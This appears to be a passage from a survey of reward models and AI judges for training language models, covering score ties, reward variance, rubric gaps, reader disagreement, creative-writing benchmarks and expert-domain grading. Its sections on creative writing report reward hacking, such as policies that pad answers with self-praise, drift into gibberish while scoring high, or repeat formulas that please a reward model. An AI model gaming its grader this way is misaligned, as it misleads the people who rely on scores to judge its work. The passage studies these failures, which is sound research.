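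Ratings reduced the share of tied pairs in all eight settings and the share of completely uniform groups in seven. They led to a higher average test score in 10 of 16 comparisons, which could easily happen by chance, and many of the differences were no larger than the variation between repeated runs. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, ratings did better in seven of eight comparisons, by an average of about 1.1 points out of 100, but with the smaller judge they did better in only three of eight.

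The ratings were not consistently more accurate than true-or-false verdicts. Measured against the majority verdict of three stronger models, GPT-OSS-20B's ratings were less accurate than its true-or-false verdicts in all four of its settings. Yet this was the judge whose ratings usually trained better policies than its verdicts did. A likely reason is that when a judge rates two responses 6 and 8, the policy can learn from the difference, even if a plain verdict would be "true" for both.

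Developers can also introduce ties when they save money by asking the judge about every criterion in a single call instead of making a separate call for each. The single call produced more tied pairs in seven of the eight settings and more uniform groups in all eight, and the resulting policies did better in only 6 of 16 comparisons. It also made the judge less accurate in seven settings, so the ties may not explain the policies' weaker results.

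A finer scale helps only if the extra differences are real. GRPO can give small gaps as much weight as large ones, and if the judge rates the same answer slightly differently each time, many of the small gaps will be noise. Noise tends to cancel out across many prompts, but a slight bias toward longer answers would break every tie in their favor.

### Accurate rankings that teach slowly

A reward model can rank responses correctly but score them so close together that the policy barely improves. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measure this separation by the reward variance, which they show is equal to

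½ × average of (r(y) − r(y′))²

where y and y′ are two responses that the policy writes independently to the same prompt. Accuracy depends only on which of the two scores higher, while reward variance depends on the size of the gap. Shrinking every gap to a tenth leaves accuracy unchanged but reduces the variance to a hundredth.

Low variance in the scores provably slows down policy-gradient training, the family of methods that includes GRPO. When the scores of likely responses are nearly equal, the gradient, which determines how far each step moves the policy's parameters, is close to zero, and it can't grow back quickly during training. The time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to the variance raised to the power −1/3, so if the variance falls to a hundredth of its value, this minimum time rises by a factor of about 4.6.

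A reward model that ranks every pair correctly can train a policy more slowly than one that gets nearly every pair wrong. The inaccurate model only has to give one good response a much higher score than all the others. The proof uses a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for each possible response, instead of a real language model.

Razin and colleagues also ran experiments with Pythia, a 2.8-billion-parameter policy. They used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the true score, so these results don't involve human judgments. They trained several reward models on labels from ArmoRM and built another by moving ArmoRM's scores closer together without changing their order. The table shows four of the scores they used for training, adjusted to a common scale.

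| Source of the reward | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's own responses |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model trained on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Reward model trained on other models' responses | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| True score | 0.256 | 100% |
| True score, squeezed together | 0.111 | 100% |

The squeezed version raised the true score much more slowly than the less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of passes through the training prompts, one learned reward model even worked better than the true score. This advantage doesn't last, because with longer training learned reward models reach their limit sooner, and over-optimisation may then lower the true score.

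After one pass, improvement in the true score correlated with reward variance at 0.83 and with accuracy on the policy's own responses at −0.28. The researchers deliberately included a perfectly accurate model with low variance, so the negative correlation doesn't mean that accuracy is harmful. An average of variance and accuracy predicted improvement best, with a correlation of 0.94.

These experiments used RLOO, which is similar to GRPO but doesn't divide scores by the group's standard deviation. If a reward model shrinks the gaps between scores evenly, that division should undo much of the shrinking, but it can't separate exact ties. The researchers, however, say that the theory's implications also hold for GRPO. None of this affects best-of-n sampling, where only the order of the scores matters and a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice.

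Reward variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model. A reward model may separate a weak policy's responses well but give nearly equal scores to all of a stronger policy's responses. When the researchers paired four public reward models with several policies, the best reward model varied from policy to policy. High variance also wasn't enough to make a reward model the best. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy, and training with it produced the largest gains in its own score, but not in the true score, because it was inaccurate.

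### Criteria missing from the rubric

A policy gets no reward for a quality that the rubric doesn't list, however precisely the judge scores the rest. This becomes a problem when a language model writes the rubric, because many requirements in a request are unstated and the model may omit them. One example in *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) is a walking tour for elderly people, which needs rest breaks and accessible routes even if the user mentions neither.

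The benchmark contains 1,147 pairs of responses with human preference labels. For each prompt, two annotators independently wrote a rubric of yes-or-no criteria without seeing the responses, and a senior reviewer merged the two. Most of the final rubrics have four to six criteria. The researchers had AI judges compare the responses with no rubric, with a rubric the judge wrote itself, and with the human-written rubric.

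Model judges that wrote their own rubrics chose the right response about 58% of the time, and the researchers reported a 27-point accuracy gap between model-written and human rubrics. Giving the judges more computing time to write rubrics did little to narrow the gap. The judges were good at checking explicit instructions but often failed to infer unstated ones.

The gap would probably be smaller on ordinary pairs, because the researchers selected difficult ones. In many of them, the worse response was at least 1.5 times as long, better formatted or more confident in tone. Reward models and judges without rubrics did no better than chance on these pairs. A good rubric helps most when a response's appearance is misleading, so the benchmark shows how much missing criteria can matter in difficult cases.

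Other evidence suggests that models can generate most of the right criteria but do poorly at choosing among them. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *The Coverage Selection Gap*, studied due diligence, the checking of contracts and other documents before a business deal. Experts wrote a rubric of 58 to 73 criteria for each of four test tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol read the same documents and proposed criteria in five ways, such as going through each contractual provision or following a company's name across documents.

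The full pool of proposals covered 87.6% of the experts' criteria. But when the system ranked the proposals without seeing the experts' rubric, its top 60 covered only 34.9%. A different 60 from the same pool would have covered all 87.6%. For an expert rubric of 65 criteria, training on the system's top 60 would reward about 23 of them, compared with about 57 for the better selection.

Much of the loss comes from the ranking method, which scored each proposal by its average similarity to the five nearest others. Criteria that the model proposed many times therefore ranked highest. As Karkehabadi and colleagues point out, a rare but important requirement can get a low score. InsTag's frequency filter had the same weakness. A better ranking method might recover many of the missing criteria.

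The 87.6% figure calls for caution because it comes from four tasks, and because GPT-5.6 Sol both proposed the criteria and decided which ones matched the experts', with no person checking the matches. Due diligence also suits this approach, because many criteria correspond to facts in the documents. For example, one expert criterion requires the summary to include a contract's total value of $43.2 million. A model can find that figure by searching the documents systematically, but it has no such documents to search when deciding what makes a condolence letter tactful. This may be why models did so much better here than on the unstated requirements in *RubricBench*.

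Adding a new way of reading the documents raised coverage by 6 to 10 percentage points, while generating more proposals in the existing ways added at most 1.5. *Rubricon* (2026) fills gaps in a related way, by giving a model several rubrics for the same prompt and having it copy useful criteria that the current rubric lacks. The instructions forbid the model to invent new criteria, which keeps out irrelevant additions but prevents it from recovering a requirement that all the rubrics omit.

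Human-written rubrics leave things out too. The senior reviewers for *RubricBench* kept only criteria the annotators agreed on, and removed those that seemed subjective or ambiguous. This makes the rubric more reliable as a reference, but if one annotator thinks a letter should mention faith and the other doesn't, the rubric won't include a criterion about it.

### When readers disagree

Readers often disagree about which response is better, and a single score can't show how they divide. Suppose 60% of readers prefer letter A and 40% prefer letter B. If the training labels reflect this split, the Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when A scores about 0.41 points higher than B, which is ln(0.6/0.4).

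That gap reflects the overall split in preferences but not its cause. It would be the same whether 60 readers in 100 always preferred A and the rest always preferred B, or every reader found the choice hard and picked A 60% of the time. A developer could please many more people by writing different letters for different readers in the first case, but doing so would make little difference in the second.

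Most labelling methods don't even preserve the split. If an AI judge always picks A, every label records a win for A, and the reward model can keep lowering its loss by widening the gap between the two scores. The 40% who prefer B have no influence. A majority vote among people has much the same effect, because it records a 60–40 split as a win for A.

Training can almost eliminate the answer that a minority of readers prefer, even when the reward model has learned the split in preferences perfectly. If the starting model writes A and B equally often, a reward gap of ln(1.5) in favor of A multiplies the odds of A by 1.5^(1/λ). With λ at 1, the trained policy writes A 60% of the time, which matches how often readers choose it. With λ at 0.05, the odds rise by a factor of about 3,300, and the policy writes A 99.97% of the time.

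Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, tested how well model scores match human judgments on questions with many good answers. They took 50 open-ended prompts from real chatbot conversations and collected 25 human judgments on each of 500 pairs of responses. They measured the rank correlation between people's average preference and the difference between a model's scores for the two responses. The table gives the results for four models on all the pairs, on the 65% most often rated as similar in quality, and on the 65% with the most disagreement about which response was better.

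| Model | All 500 pairs | 325 most similar | 325 most contested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-3-8B reward model | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| INF-ORM-70B reward model | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| Skywork-27B reward model | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.03 |

Even on the full set, most of the correlations were weak. Many ordinary language models did better when the researchers measured only how predictable each response was under the model, without asking for a judgment. This measure usually had a correlation of 0.35 to 0.46 with human preference on the full set. Jiang and colleagues suspect that reward models do badly on close or contested pairs because their training data consists mostly of clearer cases. The models tested date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better.

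Any rater would show some of the drop on contested pairs, because the human average is less certain there. If 60% of readers prefer A, a majority of 25 randomly chosen readers will still prefer B about 15% of the time. With three annotators, a common number in preference datasets, this happens 35% of the time. A useful comparison would be how well half of the annotators predict the other half's average on the same pairs. GPT-4o's results are harder to explain by noise in the human average, because its correlation held up on the most similar pairs but almost vanished on the contested ones.

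Jiang and colleagues also argue that reward models often give quite different scores to responses that people like equally well on average, so training favours one of them for no good reason. A score can therefore suggest a difference in quality that doesn't exist and hide a real difference between readers.

*Artificial Hivemind* is better known for its claim that different language models write strikingly similar responses. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, conclude that the published evidence doesn't establish this. One of their objections is that the paper's similarity score misses distinctions. Jiang and colleagues compared vectors that represent the meaning of each response and treated similarity above 0.8 as a sign of convergence, but 20% to 32% of pairs that answered the same prompt with different ideas also scored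 above 0.8. A developer who used this score to reward variety would overlook many real differences. Schaeffer and colleagues did not examine *Artificial Hivemind*'s results on reward models and judges.

### Keeping more than one preference

In principle, two kinds of reward model could preserve the differences between readers that a single score loses. A distributional reward model predicts the spread of opinion, such as a 60–40 split, and a personalised one takes information about the reader and gives each reader or group a separate score.

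With a personalised model, letter A can score higher for some readers and letter B for others, so the policy can learn to write whichever suits the person asking. A distributional model shows that readers disagree, but the developer still has to decide what to do about it. Averaging its predictions would produce a single score again. The developer could instead train the policy to write both kinds of letter, or to ask the user which they would like.

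The easiest form of personalisation is to describe a group in the prompt, but this didn't remove the biases that Elle found. That result is little evidence about models built for personalisation, because ordinary reward models learn from data that doesn't connect preferences with the people who hold them.

Training a purpose-built model requires either many judgments on each pair or labels that identify who gave them, and three anonymous votes provide neither. AI judges can produce many labels, but repeated verdicts from one judge vary because of the model's randomness, not differences in readers' tastes. A panel of different judges would help only if they disagreed where people do, but models tend to make the same mistakes.

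## Creative writing

A short story has no answer that a program can check. A grader can count its words or catch a character whose name changes halfway through, but a story can pass every such test and still be dull. For *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) read 50 pairs of stories on which Reddit users had voted. The winners often had an unexpected twist or a good joke, while many of the losers were dry or hard to follow. Bad grammar and incoherence did not generally distinguish the losers from the winners.

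Readers differ in taste, so any test of a grader depends on whose preferences count. A grader that learns from past preferences can also underrate good writing, because good writing is often atypical. Suppose stories with unresolved endings lose 80% of their comparisons with conventional ones, because most writers who try such endings do them badly. If a reward model can't distinguish the successful endings from the failures, it minimizes its Bradley–Terry loss by scoring every story with an unresolved ending ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4 points, below a conventional one. Training on these scores then makes the policy less likely to write unresolved endings, including ones that work.

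### Tests against trained annotators

In *Beyond Correctness*, Ying, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to separate taste from correctness. Their benchmark, WritingPreferenceBench, has 1,200 pairs of texts in English and 600 in Chinese, covering 51 kinds of writing, from poems and fantasy stories to advertisements and meeting minutes. Twenty language models each wrote five responses to every prompt, and an automatic filter removed about 15% of the responses for serious mistakes in grammar or fact, or for ignoring the prompt.

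Annotators with eight hours of training then scored the responses from 0 to 3. A score of 2 meant competent but predictable, and 3 meant creative enough to publish. A pair entered the benchmark only if at least two of three annotators agreed on the better text, the scores differed by at least one point, and the lengths were not too far apart.

On average, four scalar reward models chose the better text 52.7% of the time, and 14 prompted AI judges did so 53.9% of the time. Guessing would score 50%. One generative reward model scored 81.8% in English, and the paper suggests from this contrast that a grader may need to write out its reasoning to recognise good writing.

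That comparison is between the best result from one group and the average of another. The table gives all the results for the three generative models and the best of the scalar ones.

| Reward model | Type | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | Generative | 81.8% | 73.3% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | Generative | 62.5% | 62.6% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | Generative | 56.8% | 50.3% |
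| RM-Mistral-7B | Scalar | 62.6% | 55.6% |

The six generative results average about 65%, but only 58% without the top model. In English, the best scalar model did as well as a generative model twice its size. All three generative models reason before they answer, so reasoning can't explain why one of them beat another of the same size by 25 points. Among the prompted judges, reasoning made no consistent difference. OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length, scored 48.1% in English, while Doubao-1.5-Pro, which doesn't, scored 68.7%.

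One of the four models in the scalar average, AceMath-7B, is a reward model for mathematics. In all eight genres, its English scores match those of Skywork-Gemma-2-27B to the decimal, so someone almost certainly copied one row over the other. Dropping the duplicate would raise the average only to 53.5%. But Ying and colleagues also argue that larger reward models do no better than smaller ones, and their main English evidence is the 27-billion-parameter Skywork model's score of 46.8%, which may really be AceMath's.

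### A few poems and many advertisements

Ying and colleagues emphasize how widely accuracy varies by genre. On Chinese poetry, AceMath scored 18.2% and Skywork-Gemma 81.8%. But nearly every model's score on Chinese poetry is a multiple of one eleventh, so the genre evidently has only 11 pairs, although the paper gives a minimum of 20 per category in each language. AceMath therefore chose correctly on 2 pairs and Skywork-Gemma on 9. A model that guessed would get 2 or fewer right, or 9 or more, about 6.5% of the time, so guessing alone could produce one or two such results among the study's 21 models.

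English scriptwriting, where several judges scored below 25%, seems to have 23 pairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score of 34.8% there is 8 correct out of 23, which is within the range expected from guessing.

The results for Chinese promotional writing are more worrying because they come from about 118 pairs. All 14 judges scored below 50%, with an average of 37.5%. A judge that couldn't recognise good advertising copy would score about 50%. These judges more often chose the text that the annotators liked less, and a policy trained on their verdicts would learn to write more of it. Since every judge saw the same pairs, the cause could be a preference shared by the models or something unusual about the annotators. In either case, a majority vote among the judges would have gone against the annotators.

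The benchmark also doesn't separate taste from length and basic competence as cleanly as its description implies. The preferred English texts average 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840. The medians are closer, at 962 and 792, so some very long preferred texts account for much of the gap. The accuracy of always choosing the longer text would be a helpful baseline. Annotators can give a 1 under the scoring guidelines for writing in the wrong language or following a rigid template, and 1 is the median score of the rejected Chinese texts. Some pairs may therefore differ in basic competence as well as creativity.

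### Predicting Reddit votes

Scalar reward models do far better on LitBench, a test built by Fein and colleagues. It uses stories that people wrote for r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where users post story ideas and vote on one another's responses. LitBench has 2,480 pairs of stories for testing and 43,827 older pairs for training.

Votes depend on more than quality, so the researchers filtered the pairs. Each story needed at least ten votes, and they discarded pairs in which the two totals differed by less than 25%. Earlier stories have more time to collect votes, so the researchers kept only pairs in which the winner appeared later than the loser. The longer story won in 65% of the remaining pairs, so a program could have scored 65% by always choosing the longer one. The researchers then removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often.

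These filters mattered more than the amount of data. A one-billion-parameter reward model trained on 395,000 pairs without the timing rule levelled off at 65% accuracy on the balanced test. The model reached 70% when trained on 1.03 million pairs with the timing rule but no length balancing, and it favoured the longer story in most comparisons. Training on the much smaller filtered set gave better results than training on either of these sets.

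Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the best of the prompted judges, with 73% accuracy. The two smallest open models scored 58% and 60%. Reward models that the team trained on the older votes reached 78%, whether they gave a number or named the better story. When the team trained generative models to write out reasoning first, imitating explanations by GPT-4.1, accuracy fell to 72%. This comparison is a fairer test of reasoning than the one in *Beyond Correctness*, because the trained models all learned from the same votes. The result also fits the story-writing experiments by Raychev and colleagues, in which judges that answered directly usually trained better policies.

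Some forms of reasoning may not be harmful. In *UniCreative*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used LitBench to train a judge that receives a list of criteria written for the prompt and then names a winner. The 8-billion-parameter version reached 80.7%, and a version with only 0.6 billion parameters reached 72.8%, about the same as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Such a small model is unlikely to have better literary judgment than Claude, so it probably learned patterns specific to this Reddit forum. LitBench's labels are votes by Reddit users, not expert annotations as Wei and colleagues describe them. Fein and colleagues note that these users are disproportionately male, educated and middle-aged.

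### Why the tests disagree

The two benchmarks differ in almost every respect that could affect a grader's accuracy.

| | WritingPreferenceBench | LitBench |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the texts | 20 language models | Reddit users |
| Reference judgment | Trained annotators | Reddit votes |
| Length | English winners 73% longer on average | Balanced |
| Scalar reward models | 47–63%, existing models | Up to 78%, trained on earlier votes |
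| Prompted judges | 42–69% | 58–73% |

Training data probably explains a good part of the gap between the scalar models. In *Writing-Zero*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested reward models on 1,036 pairs of mostly Chinese creative and workplace writing, with preference labels from their own company, Alibaba. A Skywork model that scored 94.3% on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, scored only 56.4% on these pairs. A scalar model the team trained on its own preference data, including 30,000 pairs about writing, scored 64.7%. Training on similar judgments helped, but the model's score was still well below the 78% on LitBench.

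Reddit votes may be easier to predict because each total combines many readers' reactions, and because the voters share a forum with its own conventions. Some of the instructions that Fein and colleagues tried on their judges asked which story Reddit users would upvote. Three annotators applying a scoring guide are a smaller group with different priorities. Neither the votes nor the annotators' scores are the one correct reference, since a developer who wants popular stories for an online forum has good reason to use the votes, but a literary magazine might not.

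Fein and colleagues also tested whether their reward model's choices match people's preferences when language models write the stories. They had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and used the reward model to pick the best and worst of each set. For each pair, between 10 and 13 of 46 crowdworkers in Britain and the United States said which story they preferred. The crowdworkers chose the story the reward model had rated best 57% of the time and the other story 41% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance on the same task.

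The reward model clearly learned something that transfers, but the advantage is small for such an extreme comparison. If its scores follow a bell curve, the highest- and lowest-scoring of 64 stories are nearly five standard deviations apart, yet readers still often preferred the lowest-scoring one. But the 57% isn't directly comparable with the 78% on votes. If readers split 60–40 over a pair, even a grader that always picks the majority's choice will agree with individual readers only 60% of the time.

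### Longer answers and self-praise

Training a policy on a writing score exposes faults that accuracy figures don't reveal. Jia and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B-Base, a pretrained model without instruction tuning, with two different rewards. The first came from their scalar reward model, used with GRPO. The second came from a generative reward model that reads two responses, writes principles suited to the request, critiques both responses and scores each out of 10. For the second reward, the training algorithm randomly picked one of the policy's responses to each prompt as a reference. The other responses earned +1 if they beat the reference and −1 otherwise.

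The policy trained on the scalar score learned to write long responses followed by explanations of how well they met the user's request. The table gives average response lengths on a creative-writing test. The paper doesn't give the unit of length.

| Model | Response | Self-explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the scalar score | 1,872 | 417 |
| Trained on pairwise verdicts | 1,292 | 58 |
| Company's instruction-tuned model, for comparison | 1,251 | 125 |

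Some of the scalar-trained policy's responses also turned into unreadable gibberish. Yet that policy had the highest score of any model in the comparison on WritingBench, a public benchmark that a language model grades. It received 8.87 out of 10, while the pairwise-trained policy, Writing-Zero, received 8.29. A separate reward model, which the team had trained on human preferences for its own test prompts, ranked the two policies the other way, giving Writing-Zero 3.84 and the scalar-trained policy 2.83.

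Before policy training, the scalar reward model chose the better text in 64.7% of the creative-writing pairs, while the generative one, which had learned from far less data, did so in 57.5%. This is another case in which the more accurate grader trained the worse policy. The two runs used different algorithms as well as different rewards, so the experiment can't show whether pairwise comparison, written critiques or the simple +1 and −1 rewards caused the difference.

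### When a task label outweighs the judge

*UniCreative* trains a policy with a reward that depends directly on whether a prompt is labeled long-form or short-form. The policy should outline a long piece before writing it and write a short one directly, because Wei and colleagues believe that outlines keep novels coherent but make slogans and greetings stiff.

A response earns 2 points if the judge prefers it to another response from the same group and loses 2 if the judge doesn't. It loses 5 points if it uses an outline for a prompt labelled short-form or omits one for a prompt labelled long-form. Ignoring length penalties, which can reach 5 points, a response that wins its comparison but breaks the outline rule scores 2 − 5 = −3, while one that loses but follows the rule scores −2. The response the judge prefers therefore gets the lower reward whenever it is the only one of the two that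 breaks the rule. If the prompt's label is wrong, training pushes the policy towards the wrong approach no matter how good the judge is.

Many requests fit neither label. Wei and colleagues acknowledge a grey area that includes long social-media threads and short analytical essays. They also describe the policy's ability to decide when to plan as emergent, although the reward trains it directly. On 400 test prompts, the 8-billion-parameter policy's accuracy at choosing the right approach rose from 74.5% to 91.4%, while the 1.7-billion-parameter policy's accuracy fell from 64.7% to 56.8%.

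Writing scores rose at every policy size. The largest policy improved from 77.1 to 82.4 out of 100 on WritingBench, and from 73.7 to 80.8 on the literature and art questions. The smallest gained more than ten points overall even though it had become worse at deciding when to plan, so much of the improvement must have other causes. Jia and colleagues' scalar-trained policy also received its inflated score on WritingBench, so gains there are weak evidence of better writing unless readers confirm them.

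### Penalties that change during training

Developers can sometimes catch exploits by reading the policy's work as it trains. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) used a language model to do this in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*. They trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen policy for 200 steps, using LitBench's prompts and its 8-billion-parameter scalar reward model. Every five steps, GLM 5.2, a large open model, read 32 of the policy's recent stories along with their scores. It looked for faults in the stories that had scored above their group's average, because training reinforces those stories.

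When GLM 5.2 found a new fault in the responses to at least two prompts, it described the fault, and the system added the description to a list of penalties. A smaller model checked every new story against the list and subtracted half a point for each match. The system dropped a penalty once sampled stories stopped triggering it. The reward model remained the main source of reward.

The system found 15 exploits in creative writing, including these:

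- dialogue that goes in circles while sounding profound
- plots whose stakes grow to a cosmic scale
- sentimental epilogues that go on too long
- sceptics or villains who change their minds immediately
- a line from the prompt repeated as a refrain
- fragments of invented documents in the middle of the story

The team measured quality with EQ-Bench Creative Writing v3, in which GLM 5.2 scored 96 stories from each saved version of the policy against 22 criteria.

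| Training | Highest score | Final score | Reward model's score near the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 58.9 | 54.8 | 12.19 |
| With evolving penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 | 10.93 |

Without penalties, the benchmark score rose and then fell while the reward model's score kept rising, which is the usual sign of over-optimisation. Stopping training at the benchmark's peak would have recovered 4.1 of the 5.7 points between the final benchmark scores with and without penalties. But a developer would have needed the benchmark to find that peak, and training with penalties reached a higher one.

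GLM 5.2 both wrote the penalties and graded the stories on the benchmark. If its penalties target sentimental epilogues, it will presumably also mark them down as a judge, so part of the gain may come from training the policy to match GLM's preferences. Baldo and colleagues checked for this in their other task, clinical counselling, where the penalties also helped according to two other judges. They report no such check for the stories.

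The counselling experiments also tested an alternative, repairing the reward model. The team built about 15,000 new preference pairs that marked responses with known exploits as losers, added them to the original 30,000 or so, and retrained the model. Its accuracy on test pairs barely changed, from 78.5% to 78.6%. A new policy trained on it still improved and then declined on the outside benchmark, mostly because it used different exploits.

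### How a good idea becomes a formula

Some of the 15 exploits wouldn't be faults in a single story. For example, one penalty applies to final twists that reveal a character's hidden heroism, but Fein and colleagues noticed unexpected twists in stories that won Reddit votes. A twist surprises readers partly because most stories don't have the same one. The reward model learned from varied stories by many writers, but during the policy's training it scored stories from that policy alone, which could repeat whatever had scored well.

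By the end of training without penalties, almost all of the policy's stories contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. A scalar reward model can't detect this repetition because it scores each story separately, so the thousandth story about a galactic empire can score as highly as the first. Comparing stories within a group doesn't solve the problem either. Once all 16 stories for a prompt are about galactic empires, the shared setting no longer affects their relative scores, so the reward doesn't discourage it.

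Formulas also spread to the policy's reasoning before it writes, although the reward model didn't score that reasoning. The share of it that named r/WritingPrompts, the forum whose votes had shaped the reward model, rose from 1% to 59%. The policy apparently learned to refer to the forum in its reasoning, but this doesn't show that it was deliberately writing for the forum's voters.

Raychev and colleagues found a similar case, in which the opening lines were identical. Both cases concern repetition by a single policy, which is easier to establish than the disputed claim in *Artificial Hivemind* about similarity between models.

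A list of penalties can suppress formulas after they appear, but it may also discourage good uses of a technique. A story with a heroic twist loses half a point whether one story in a hundred has such a twist or all of them do. To reward variety, a developer would have to compare stories across prompts or against the policy's earlier work, using a similarity measure that distinguishes new ideas from new wording.

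### Scoring creativity directly

Some researchers reward originality directly instead of relying on a preference score to capture it. *Training Emergent Joint Associations* (Singh, Singha and colleagues, 2025) starts from a psychological theory that creative people connect ideas that most people keep apart. Its reward, based on tests of human creativity, measures how unusual the connections in a response are, how many there are, how many subjects they span, and how fully the response develops them.

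Language models grade all four using checklists, which the researchers calibrated with 50 samples annotated by people. They then trained several models for 100 rounds. Story scores from the automatic evaluator released with LitBench improved by 9.8% to 13.4%. On a sample of stories, the reward correlated with human ratings of creativity at 0.78.

That correlation is fairly strong, but it was measured on the stories that people rated. A policy trained on the reward for longer could learn to write stories that satisfy the checklists without impressing readers. Two of the four parts make this more likely, because a story can gain points by making more connections and explaining each at greater length. A story built on one precise metaphor might score lower than a story with fifteen loose ones.

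Singh and colleagues warn of circularity, because language models supplied the reward and similar models evaluated the results. The programming results partly avoid this problem, because the researchers ran the code against tests. Two of the reported models improved, by 8.3% and 7.2%, and a third got 1.5% worse, though another table in the paper gives slightly different figures for the same models. The tests show that the gains on code didn't come simply from fooling a grader, but they don't show whether the stories improved.

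### What readers made of the trained models

Jia and colleagues applied their pairwise method to the company's instruction-tuned model to produce Writing-R1. They then had people compare finished models directly on 166 prompts.

| Writing-R1 compared with | Better | Same | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| The instruction-tuned model it started from | 47 | 106 | 13 |
| The same model trained on the scalar score | 28 | 120 | 18 |

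The first row is good evidence that training on AI feedback can improve writing by human standards, even though raters saw no difference on most prompts. The second row is much less clear, because a split at least as uneven as 28 to 18 would happen nearly one time in five even if raters had no real preference between the two models. The large differences in length and self-praise came from the policies that started from the pretrained model, and this comparison left those policies out.

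The paper doesn't describe the raters, so their verdicts can't be assumed to match those of novelists, poets or editors. Professional readers might notice stock phrasing that others overlook, or dislike qualities that win votes on Reddit. They would also need to read many pieces by the same model. A reader who sees one story about a galactic empire may reasonably prefer it to the alternative, without discovering that the policy writes only such stories.

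## Medicine, law and other expert fields

A question about a drug, a tax rule or a filing deadline is more likely than a question about a story's quality to have an answer that specialists could confirm, so a grader's verdict on it can be right or wrong. But a grader that lacks the knowledge to check the answer has to rely on other signs of quality, such as confident wording, neat organisation and detail, which a response can have even when it is wrong on the point that matters most.

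### One sentence in a medical answer

Suppose a man who had a heart attack two years ago asks what he can take for migraines now that paracetamol no longer helps. Two answers are equally sympathetic and well organised. Both include advice to treat an attack early, a list of common triggers, a warning that taking painkillers too often can cause headaches, and guidance on when to see a doctor. They differ in one sentence. In answer A, that sentence is a warning against triptans, a common group of migraine drugs, with a suggestion to ask his doctor about alternatives. In answer B, it is a recommendation for sumatriptan, which is a triptan.

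Triptans narrow blood vessels, which makes them unsafe for someone who has had a heart attack, so a doctor would reject answer B. An AI judge might lack this information, or might state the risk when asked directly but fail to connect it with the heart attack in the prompt. Answer B may even look more helpful, because it names a drug while answer A sends the man back to his doctor.

Because training magnifies small differences in score, even a slightly higher score for B could lead the policy to recommend triptans in most of its answers to patients like this one.

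### GPT-4 compared with dietitians and psychologists

*Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2024) is an early comparison of an AI judge with experts. The researchers wrote 25 prompts about diet and 25 about mental health, and had GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-turbo answer each one. Ten registered dietitians and ten clinical psychologists chose the better answer to each prompt in their own field, and GPT-4 judged the same pairs. They later recruited ten lay users per field to do the same.

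| Agreement on the better answer | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Experts with one another | 75% | 72% |
| GPT-4 with experts | 64% | 60% |
| GPT-4, told to act as an expert, with experts | 68% | 64% |
| GPT-4 with lay users | 80% | 80% |

GPT-4 agreed with lay users more than with experts in both fields. Szymanski and colleagues suggest that this is because developers mostly use lay people's preferences to train language models.

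The samples are small. Every figure for GPT-4 is a multiple of 4%, which suggests that the researchers counted agreement over the 25 prompts. If so, telling GPT-4 to act as an expert changed the result on only one prompt in each field, and the 64% for dietetics is compatible with a true rate from about 45% to 80%.

In a written explanation, one psychologist called an answer harmful because it told the user what condition they probably had, based on a couple of vague symptoms. GPT-4 often missed problems of this kind, and its own explanations mostly repeated details from the prompt and the answers. It also tended to treat more detailed answers as clearer. The experts preferred answers a client could take in, and one psychologist liked a short answer because too much information might worry a reader with obsessive-compulsive disorder.

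### Questions the judge cannot answer

GPT-4 is now several generations old, and a judge that knows more should grade better. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested how much a judge's grading depends on whether it can answer the question itself. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with full solutions, spending about an hour on each. One is about how a company should record a two-year telephone lease in its accounts. The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, with reference answers written by GPT-4. They corrected 15 of these references, which had wrong answers or faulty reasoning.

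Six models answered all 200 questions, and people marked each response three times as correct, incorrect or unsure. The professionals who wrote the finance questions also marked the responses to them. Five of the models then graded the responses. Because each judge had answered the questions, the researchers could compare its grading on questions it got right with its grading on those it got wrong. The table gives the judges' agreement with the human markers as Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

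| Judge | Answered correctly, no reference | Answered correctly, human reference | Answered wrongly, no reference | Answered wrongly, human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.69 |
| Phi-4 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.65 |

Without a reference, the judges did little better than chance on questions they couldn't answer. Kappa depends partly on how many of the responses are correct, so the results for questions the judges could and couldn't answer aren't strictly comparable. But the gap also appeared in a second task, where the judge chose between one correct and one incorrect response. In that task, GPT-4o's agreement was 0.78 on questions it had answered correctly and 0.30 on the others.

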